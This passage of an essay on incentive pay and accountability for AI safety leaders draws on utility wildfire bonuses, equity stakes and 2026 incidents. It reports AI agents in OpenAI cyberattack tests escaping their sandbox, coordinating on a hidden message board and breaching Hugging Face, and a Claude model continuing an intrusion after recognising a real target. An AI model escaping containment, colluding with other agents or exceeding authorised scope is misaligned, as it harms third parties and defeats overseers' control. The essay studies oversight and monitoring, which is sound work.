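Counting small fires is a much better safety measure than counting sprained wrists, because every catastrophic wildfire starts as a small one. If one ignition in 500 becomes a catastrophe, a utility that cuts its ignitions from 100 a year to 60 lowers its yearly chance of causing a catastrophe from 18 per cent to 11 per cent. It would earn a bonus while still causing a catastrophe about once every nine years. This calculation assumes that the fires it prevented were as dangerous as the rest. The risk would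 hardly change if they were mostly in damp valleys, where ignitions are easy to prevent and rarely spread.

The Eaton Fire of January 2025 killed 19 people and destroyed more than 9,400 buildings near Los Angeles. Southern California Edison has acknowledged that its equipment may have started the fire. In February 2026 the pay committee of its parent, Edison International, cut the bonuses of three top executives by 40 per cent and those of other senior executives by about 20 per cent, according to Insurance Journal's *Edison Is Slashing Top Executive Bonuses After Deadly LA Fire* (2026). Pasadena Now, citing Bloomberg, reported that the 40 per cent cut applied to six executives and put the total at an estimated $2 million.

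Pedro Pizarro, Edison International's chief executive, supported the decision but said the cut was "not a reflection on company performance or on the executives' performance". If he was right, the committee imposed something like strict liability, under which executives lose pay after a disaster whether or not they were careless. Economists can defend that, since executives can easily escape a penalty that depends on proving fault. But the cut was small compared with the rest of his pay. His total package rose by 20 per cent to $16.6 million that year as profits grew, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Edison executive pay soars despite devastating Eaton fire*.

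The committee had been harsher the only other time it cut pay because of a fire, when some executives lost their whole bonus after a 2018 wildfire. As with Transocean, nobody could have predicted the size of the cut from the contract. When the committee acted, 13 months after the Eaton Fire, state investigators had not determined the fire's cause, so a rule that cancelled all incentive pay once investigators had found the utility responsible would not yet have applied.

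The state seems to expect some distortion of the figures as well. Southern California Edison's safety report to the California Public Utilities Commission has a section on how its safety measures affect executive pay and what controls the company has against bias. These measures include serious injuries and the repair backlog. The backlog is a process measure, which executives can improve by fixing poles or by reclassifying repairs as less urgent.

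### What the schemes measured and who judged

| Scheme | What it measured | Type of measure | Who decided | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU rules for banks' control staff | Objectives of the risk function | Mostly process | Board's pay committee | The bank chooses the objectives, and bonuses may include its shares |
| US clawback rule | Corrected financial results | Outcome | Company, under a fixed rule | Ignores harm that leaves the accounts accurate |
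| Transocean, 2010 | Injuries and their potential severity | Outcome, with some credit for near misses | Rig managers scored incidents; the board could override the result | A blowout had little effect on the figures |
| Mines' group bonuses | Injuries that workers reported | Outcome | Workers, by reporting or staying silent | Rewards silence |
| PG&E, 2025 | Small fires and major fires, among others | Outcome, including near misses | Board, under a structure the state had approved | Prevented fires may not be the dangerous ones |
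| Edison, 2025 | One catastrophic fire | Outcome | Board's pay committee, afterwards | Small and unpredictable penalty |

Wells Fargo is the only case here in which staff plainly manipulated the figures, and they did so to meet sales targets. In the mines, there was a clear motive to conceal, but it is unclear how much was concealed. Transocean's executives received credit for safety in the year of the blowout because of an honestly compiled injury rate, so auditing every incident report would not have corrected the problem. Someone needed to ask beforehand whether the injury rate would change if the worst accident became more likely.

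Outsiders had the most influence in California, where a state office can reject a utility's pay structure before it takes effect. But after a fire, the utility's own board decides how much to cut pay. Companies in the other cases also mostly judged their own performance. New Zealand's central bank directors, by contrast, had to defend their verdict on Brash in a public letter. Transocean explained its bonus decisions in similar detail only after a regulator wrote to ask about them.

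The schemes at Transocean and the utilities also applied to executives who could order repairs, slow down work or spend more on maintenance. For risk officers, bank regulators instead tried to separate pay from the results of the business. An AI company that followed both examples would cut its chief executive's pay after a serious accident and pay its head of safety for the quality of the tests and warnings. If it put only the head of safety's bonus at risk, the chief executive, who has the power to delay a release, would lose no pay if going ahead led to an accident.

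## The record of AI companies: what could be measured and who could be held responsible

Most people at AI companies receive much of their pay in shares, which gives them a high-powered incentive that often favours release over delay. The people who judge whether a model is safe usually hold shares too, so a performance contract for the head of AI safety would operate alongside that incentive.

### What the shares are worth

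Anthropic listed on the stock market on 19 November 2026. Its 5,300 employees held an estimated $232 billion in shares, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). That averages about $44 million each. If the total includes the seven co-founders, who each hold more than $20 billion, the average for everyone else is at most about $17 million. Early employees probably own most of the non-founders' shares, and a recent recruit may own far less than the average.

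Suppose a member of the safety staff owns $10 million in shares and expects a delayed release to lower the price by 3 per cent. Recommending the delay would cost them $300,000, more than half the yearly salary that OpenAI advertised for its head of preparedness. Since the listing, they can also see the loss on the day of the announcement. Legal experts told NPR that the demands of being a public company might cloud decisions such as whether to hold back a risky model.

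Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, received $17.96 million in 2025, of which $654,167 was salary, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* (2026). The largest part was $9.26 million in stock units that he would receive over time, and only if the company listed its shares. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei made US$18 million in 2025* reports that further grants in 2026 also depended partly on his staying at the company and partly on the listing. Neither condition measures safety. Anthropic's founders have promised to give 80 per cent of their shares to charity, which weakens their personal motive to raise the share price, but someone who wants to fund a charity still has a reason to want a high price.

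Few companies in other industries tie executives' pay to AI, and those that do mostly reward using more of it. Haggerty's *AI in Incentive Plans* describes a review of about 2,500 annual shareholder documents from 2026. Only 58 companies included AI in executives' incentives, and about seven of these had an explicit AI measure. One industrial company replaced a social and environmental target with an AI adoption target worth roughly 5 per cent of the annual plan. Haggerty notes that a deployment target can reward installing tools that nobody uses. In one of his few examples that involve caution, an executive's personal goals included writing guidelines for AI use and managing its risks. His examples include an insurer and a retailer, so they are only indirect evidence about companies that develop AI.

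### Paying risk evaluators in cash

Some people who work on AI safety have proposed paying risk evaluators in cash instead of shares, so that the evaluators do not lose money by raising an alarm. The contract could then use a smaller penalty, as in the earlier example.

The main objection is that the loss makes a warning more believable. If an evaluator recommends a delay that will cost them $300,000, their colleagues can see that they mean it. But the loss also discourages warnings. Suppose the evaluator would pay $1 million of their own money to prevent a particular accident, and a delay would certainly prevent it. With $300,000 at stake, they will recommend the delay only if they think the accident is at least 30 per cent likely. The board will hear strong warnings and take them seriously, but it will not hear about a 10 per cent chance of the accident, even though it would presumably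 want to.

Another objection to paying evaluators in cash is that staff may more readily accept a costly decision from someone who is paid the way they are and seems to be on their side. A critic replied that a company's response to a risk estimate should not depend on how loyal the evaluator seems. The person who raised the objection agreed but did not expect companies to reach that ideal soon. That person still concluded that companies should pay evaluators in cash.

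The cost seems manageable. One participant in the discussion estimated that mid-level engineers and researchers at the largest companies earned $800,000 to $900,000 a year, about two-thirds of it in shares. Paying 1,000 such people cash instead of shares would cost about $600 million a year, but a company with 50 evaluators would need only $30 million. Deciding who counts as an evaluator is harder, especially when people move between research and safety work. The chief executive would still own shares, so paying evaluators in cash would not help if they gave a clear warning and the chief executive ignored it.

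A more extreme version would pay evaluators nothing until their judgments proved correct, and then give them an enormous prize. This would exclude people without savings, and those who could afford to work unpaid might be getting money from someone with other aims.

### Safety leaders who left or changed jobs

Turnover makes a contract that pays years later harder to run, and Heidecke and Scandinaro were not the only safety leaders at OpenAI to leave or change jobs in 2026:

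- In February the company dissolved its Mission Alignment team. The team's leader, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist" and resigned in July, according to Gizmodo's *Yet another safety leader at OpenAI has left*.
- Mia Glaese, the head of alignment, took charge of both research and safety, with Saachi Jain under her as interim head of safety systems, according to ThePrint's *OpenAI safety chief Johannes Heidecke to leave firm after reshuffle*.
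- Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams, left in July. Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, left after less than a year, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026).
- David Robinson resigned in September. Some headlines called him the head of safety, but he ran the work on safety transparency, according to Sputnik's *OpenAI Safety Head David Robinson Resigns* (2026).

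OpenAI described the reorganisation of preparedness as streamlining. In an Atlantic article summarised in Kommersant's *Глава отдела безопасности OpenAI покинул компанию*, Robinson blamed the company's culture and what he considered an unsafe approach to developing AI. Neither explanation concerns performance against a target, so the departures are poor evidence about how a head of safety would respond to a dismissal rule.

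The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) gives a reasonable argument for dividing up the work. A central safety team's warnings can be filed and forgotten, while specialists working beside engineers may notice a problem sooner and get it fixed. But dividing the work makes it harder for outsiders to identify who made a decision. A company might accept that in exchange for better safety work, but it could not then hold one head responsible for all of it.

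Kommersant also reported that OpenAI had dismissed three people accused of giving confidential information to an AI safety organisation. A company may have good reasons to enforce confidentiality, but employees who know about a near miss may stay silent if they are unsure whom they are allowed to tell. A contract that relies on reports from staff should name an outside person who can receive them.

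### The warnings before OpenAI's breach

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could carry out cyberattacks. Staff had switched off some safeguards to measure what the models could do without them. The models were running as agents, which take many steps without human direction. Some escaped from the isolated test environment by exploiting previously unknown flaws in shared software, then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the incident a "warning shot".

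People at OpenAI had several chances to prevent the breach. In late May an internal team saw an agent use an improvised message board and agents reach the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to the cyberattack tests. The on-call staff advised that the tests did not have to stop. On 5 July responders investigated a failure of the shared software and found that agents had taken control of it. The responders rebuilt the software, and the tests resumed on 7 July. The leaders handling that response did not yet understand why the message board mattered.

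The agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI began stopping the tests on 19 July after another alert and linked the activity to Hugging Face the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that the company had missed and failed to act on several warnings.

A board would have trouble choosing one person to penalise. The team that saw the agents in May might have told more senior people. The on-call staff could have recommended stopping the tests in June, and whoever approved the restart in July could have waited. Someone had also left these tests outside the system that monitors models' written reasoning. OpenAI believes that its present monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

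That estimate overstates what the monitors could have caught in July, because OpenAI improved their ability to detect this kind of behaviour when it later reviewed the incident. OpenAI may still have been careless not to monitor the tests, but the board would have to estimate what the earlier monitors would have detected.

The company had both a head of safety systems and a head of preparedness in the months before the breach. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), the head of preparedness was to coordinate tests, set risk thresholds and decide when a model needed more safeguards. These duties arguably included choosing the safeguards for the July tests, but not obviously the security of the shared software or the advice of the on-call staff.

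In its technical report, OpenAI promises to clarify who may pause or stop activity when a model misbehaves, and who can approve a restart. A performance contract would need those rules first. If the head of safety could not have stopped the tests on 27 June, it would make little sense to penalise that person because the tests continued.

### A contractor and an open connection

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic checked 141,006 of its own test runs and found six in which its Claude models had broken into real systems, affecting three organisations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) traces these to a misunderstanding with Irregular, a contractor that supplied the test environments. In its instructions, Anthropic told Claude that it had no internet connection, but Claude did have one, and neither company knew.

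Claude therefore mistook the real systems it found for part of the exercise, at least at first. One model later recognised that its target was real and stopped, while another recognised this but continued. In one test, Irregular had given a fictional target the same name as a real website.

Either company could have prevented the breaches, or made them less likely, by checking every connection beforehand or watching the logs during the tests. As in the earlier example of a head of safety and a contractor, each had to be careful. Anthropic had to make sure the instructions matched the environment, and Irregular had to make sure the environment matched its description.

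| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who set up the test | OpenAI, on its own research computers | Anthropic wrote the instructions and Irregular supplied the environment |
| Who approved it | OpenAI names nobody as approving the restart on 7 July | Anthropic names nobody |
| Part played by another company | JFrog made the shared software with the unknown flaws | Irregular and Anthropic misunderstood each other about internet access |
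| What the head of safety controlled | Capability tests and risk thresholds, according to the job listing | Unclear, since Anthropic describes the failure as one between two organisations |

Anthropic wrote that it would approach the fixes as if it alone were responsible, in keeping with "a blameless postmortem culture". In a blameless postmortem, engineers describe what went wrong without fear of punishment, so that others can learn from it. A performance contract gives engineers a reason to leave out details that might cost someone a bonus. A company could judge performance in a separate inquiry that excludes what employees said in the postmortem, but employees would have to trust that nobody would pass it on.

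The search also shows how fining a head of safety for each recorded incident can punish good work. Anthropic had recorded no incidents in these tests before July 2026. At $400,000 per incident, the figure used earlier for near misses, a head who ordered the search would lose $1.2 million for the three incidents it found. Without the search, the head might well lose nothing, because neither of the two affected organisations that Anthropic reached had noticed the intrusion. The contract should therefore exempt incidents that the company finds and reports itself, or at least penalise them much less than those that outsiders find first.

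### Credit for a model that stays unreleased

After the breach, OpenAI paused some training and kept its largest planned training run on hold, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that in September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

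Shelving the model was probably OpenAI's most valuable safety decision that year if the model would have caused an accident. But if customers could have used it without serious trouble, the decision lost the company money and deprived customers of a useful product. Because the model was shelved, nobody will observe which would have happened. The company was also under unusual public scrutiny, so it may have had commercial reasons for caution.

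A bonus for every shelved model would encourage the head of safety to block good ones, and a bonus for accident-free years would reward luck as well as care. But outside testers can still examine a shelved model, so a contract can reward accurate warnings instead.

Suppose the head must state the probability, p, that outside testers will catch the model exceeding its authority in an agreed set of trials. The head does this before anyone decides about the release, and the company has the trials run whatever it decides. It then deducts

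$1 million × (p − o)²

from the head's pay, where o is 1 if the testers catch the model doing so and 0 if they do not. A head who believes the probability is 30 per cent and says so expects to lose $210,000. Saying 10 per cent to please the chief executive raises the expected loss to $250,000, and saying 90 per cent to get the model blocked raises it to $570,000. The honest answer is the cheapest. A fixed addition to salary could cover the average loss.

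However, understating the risk would cost the head only $40,000 more than reporting it honestly, while a head with $10 million in shares might lose $300,000 from a delay. The deduction would have to be much larger, or the company would have to pay the head mainly in cash. The trials would also miss dangers that appear only when millions of people use a model, and they would need better containment than the July tests had.

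The contract also requires a record of who gave what advice. After OpenAI slowed work on the first Astra model in August, The Next Web noted that the company had not said who made the decision. If the head of safety recommended the pause and the chief executive agreed, the head should get some credit. If the chief executive ordered it after ignoring the head's earlier warnings, the head deserves credit for those warnings. Dated, signed recommendations would let a later reviewer distinguish these cases, much as the governor's signed statements did in New Zealand.

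### Six candidate measures

| Measure | How often it is available | Head's control over it | How someone could game it | Who could verify it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious incidents | Rarely, and sometimes months late | Partial, shared with security staff, contractors and managers | Not looking for them, or defining "serious" narrowly | Victims, or investigators with access to the company's logs |
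| Near misses | Often, if staff look for them | Partial | Not recording them or not passing them on | Staff who do not report to the head, using automatic logs |
| Audit findings | On a schedule set by the contract | Strong for the required steps | Preparing only for the listed checks, or choosing a lenient auditor | An auditor whom the company cannot easily replace |
| Adherence to the company's own framework | At each major training or release decision | Partial, since the chief executive can overrule the head | Rewriting the framework | A board or auditor with dated copies of the rules |
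| Test results | With each major model | Strong over the tests, weaker over the model | Changing the test conditions or dropping difficult tasks | Evaluators who run their own tests |
| Time to fix faults | After every alert | Strong only if the head can stop the work | Starting the clock late, or dismissing alerts as false | An auditor with time-stamped records |

An outside count of serious incidents would avoid relying on the company, but somebody has to decide what to include. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that uses AI to summarise news about AI incidents and hazards. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) covers the breaches at three organisations in one entry. OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026) records the closure of the preparedness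 team, which OpenAI denies. Such a monitor may help people find cases to investigate, but a bonus based on the number of entries would give the disputed closure of one team the same weight as security breaches at three organisations.

Test results depend heavily on the test conditions. After the breach, OpenAI built a test to measure how readily a model attacks computer infrastructure during the cyberattack exercises. The rate of attacks could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT customers get. Both results are useful, since the lower rate describes the product and the higher one describes the model in a laboratory, but a head of AI safety who was paid for a low rate would prefer to report the product's.

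The choice of tasks matters as well. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 exercises in the July test, and 93 per cent of the exercises that agents discussed on the message board came from that group. Removing those exercises might prevent much of the bad behaviour, but it would also hide how the models behave when they are stuck, which a head of safety needs to know.

A company can easily improve its adherence to its safety rules by changing them, and OpenAI announced a rewrite of its rules in August. A contract could avoid this problem by holding the head of safety to the rules in force at the start of the year. If the company had a good reason to change a rule, the head could ask for an exemption, and whoever judges the head's performance could read the reason.

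The time taken to fix a fault depends on the date from which it is measured. Anthropic stopped all its cyberattack tests on the day it began its review, but this was about three months after the fault began to cause harm, with the earliest incident in April. OpenAI began to stop its tests on the day of the 19 July alert, which was 22 days after the first alert and about eight weeks after staff first saw agents reach the internet.

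OpenAI's new rule for severe alerts is easier to check. If responders cannot show within 30 minutes that such an alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. An auditor could take 100 severe alerts from the records and count how often the responders met the limit. The head could improve the result by training staff and keeping someone on call at all times, or by having fewer alerts classified as severe. The auditor would therefore also need to check a sample of the less severe alerts.

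Response times and audit findings look the most suitable for a bonus, because they arrive often and an outsider can check them against records. They still leave out dangers that no monitor detects. Serious incidents are too rare and have too many causes for a pay formula, but they could trigger an inquiry into the safety head's decisions, as a breach of the inflation target did for the governor in New Zealand. Near misses and test results would be most useful as evidence in that inquiry, since paying for good figures would tempt people to distort them.

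### Boards that can be overruled

A board can see internal documents and usually has the legal power to dismiss the chief executive. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, for not being consistently candid with it. According to *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025), within days nearly 670 of about 700 employees had threatened to move to Microsoft unless he returned and the directors resigned. Altman soon returned under a new board.

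The directors had the right to fire him but could not run the company without its staff. Few heads of safety would have so many colleagues ready to quit in protest. After a bad release, a board might therefore find it much easier to dismiss the head of safety who advised against it than the chief executive who overruled that advice.

Anthropic has tried to protect its board from commercial pressure. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust can appoint four of the seven directors, and the founders effectively control the other three appointments. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the founders also keep 50.1 per cent of the votes on general shareholder matters.

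NPR reported that the trust can be dissolved if all seven co-founders agree and a majority of voting shareholders approves. If the founders' 50.1 per cent counts in that vote, they could form the majority themselves. Roberto Tallarita, an assistant professor at Harvard Law School, told NPR that founders and employees could ally against the trust in a dispute about delaying a model. Employees with large shareholdings would have a financial reason to do so. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, suggests that investors check whether the authority to pause a release would remain in place if the company missed a revenue target.

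Fan and Nguyen propose a law requiring AI start-ups to have a safety committee on the board. Founders could not abolish such a committee by a vote. But if the directors on it owed their seats to the founders, they might still be reluctant to judge a popular chief executive harshly.

### Outside auditors and evaluators

In September 2026 six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a White House accord that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, according to the Associated Press, and no court can enforce it. An auditor appointed under it could check a safety head's response times or compare a release decision with the framework. But a company that dislikes the findings may be able to replace the auditor, so the contract should at least require the company to publish its reasons.

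An embedded evaluator works inside the company and can observe decisions before an accident. Anthropic committed to accepting such evaluators in September, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, as the news agency ANI reported. An evaluator who is present when a head of safety recommends a delay can later confirm what the head knew and said.

The investigation of the July breach shows what outsiders can learn on a short visit. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two people from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices. They found that about 1,200 agents in supposedly separate environments had used the message board (Greenblatt, 2026). METR said OpenAI had removed no information important to the report's conclusions, except where the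 report noted otherwise.

According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI had asked for a review only of events from 7 to 13 July. That was enough to study how the agents cooperated, but it excluded the decisions of the team that saw the warning signs in May, the on-call advice on 27 June and the response of 5 July. A board would most need to examine these before penalising anyone.

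METR has since called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that a full investigation could take weeks or months. Investigators would ask which safeguards were active, how the agents reasoned, whether training had encouraged the behaviour and whether the planned fixes would work. These questions are mainly about the models. To judge a head of safety's performance, investigators would also need to know who received each warning, what that person had the authority to do, and what they recommended.

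One reader, in a comment on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, wanted outsiders to have the access that the US National Transportation Safety Board gets after a plane crash, required by law if companies refused. An evaluator whose access the company can end has a reason to avoid offending it, while crash investigators do not need an airline's invitation. If the head of AI safety could also lose a bonus or a job because of the evaluator's findings, the company should not be able to end that access or choose which weeks the evaluator examines. For the July breach, the evaluator would have had to examine the weeks from May onward.
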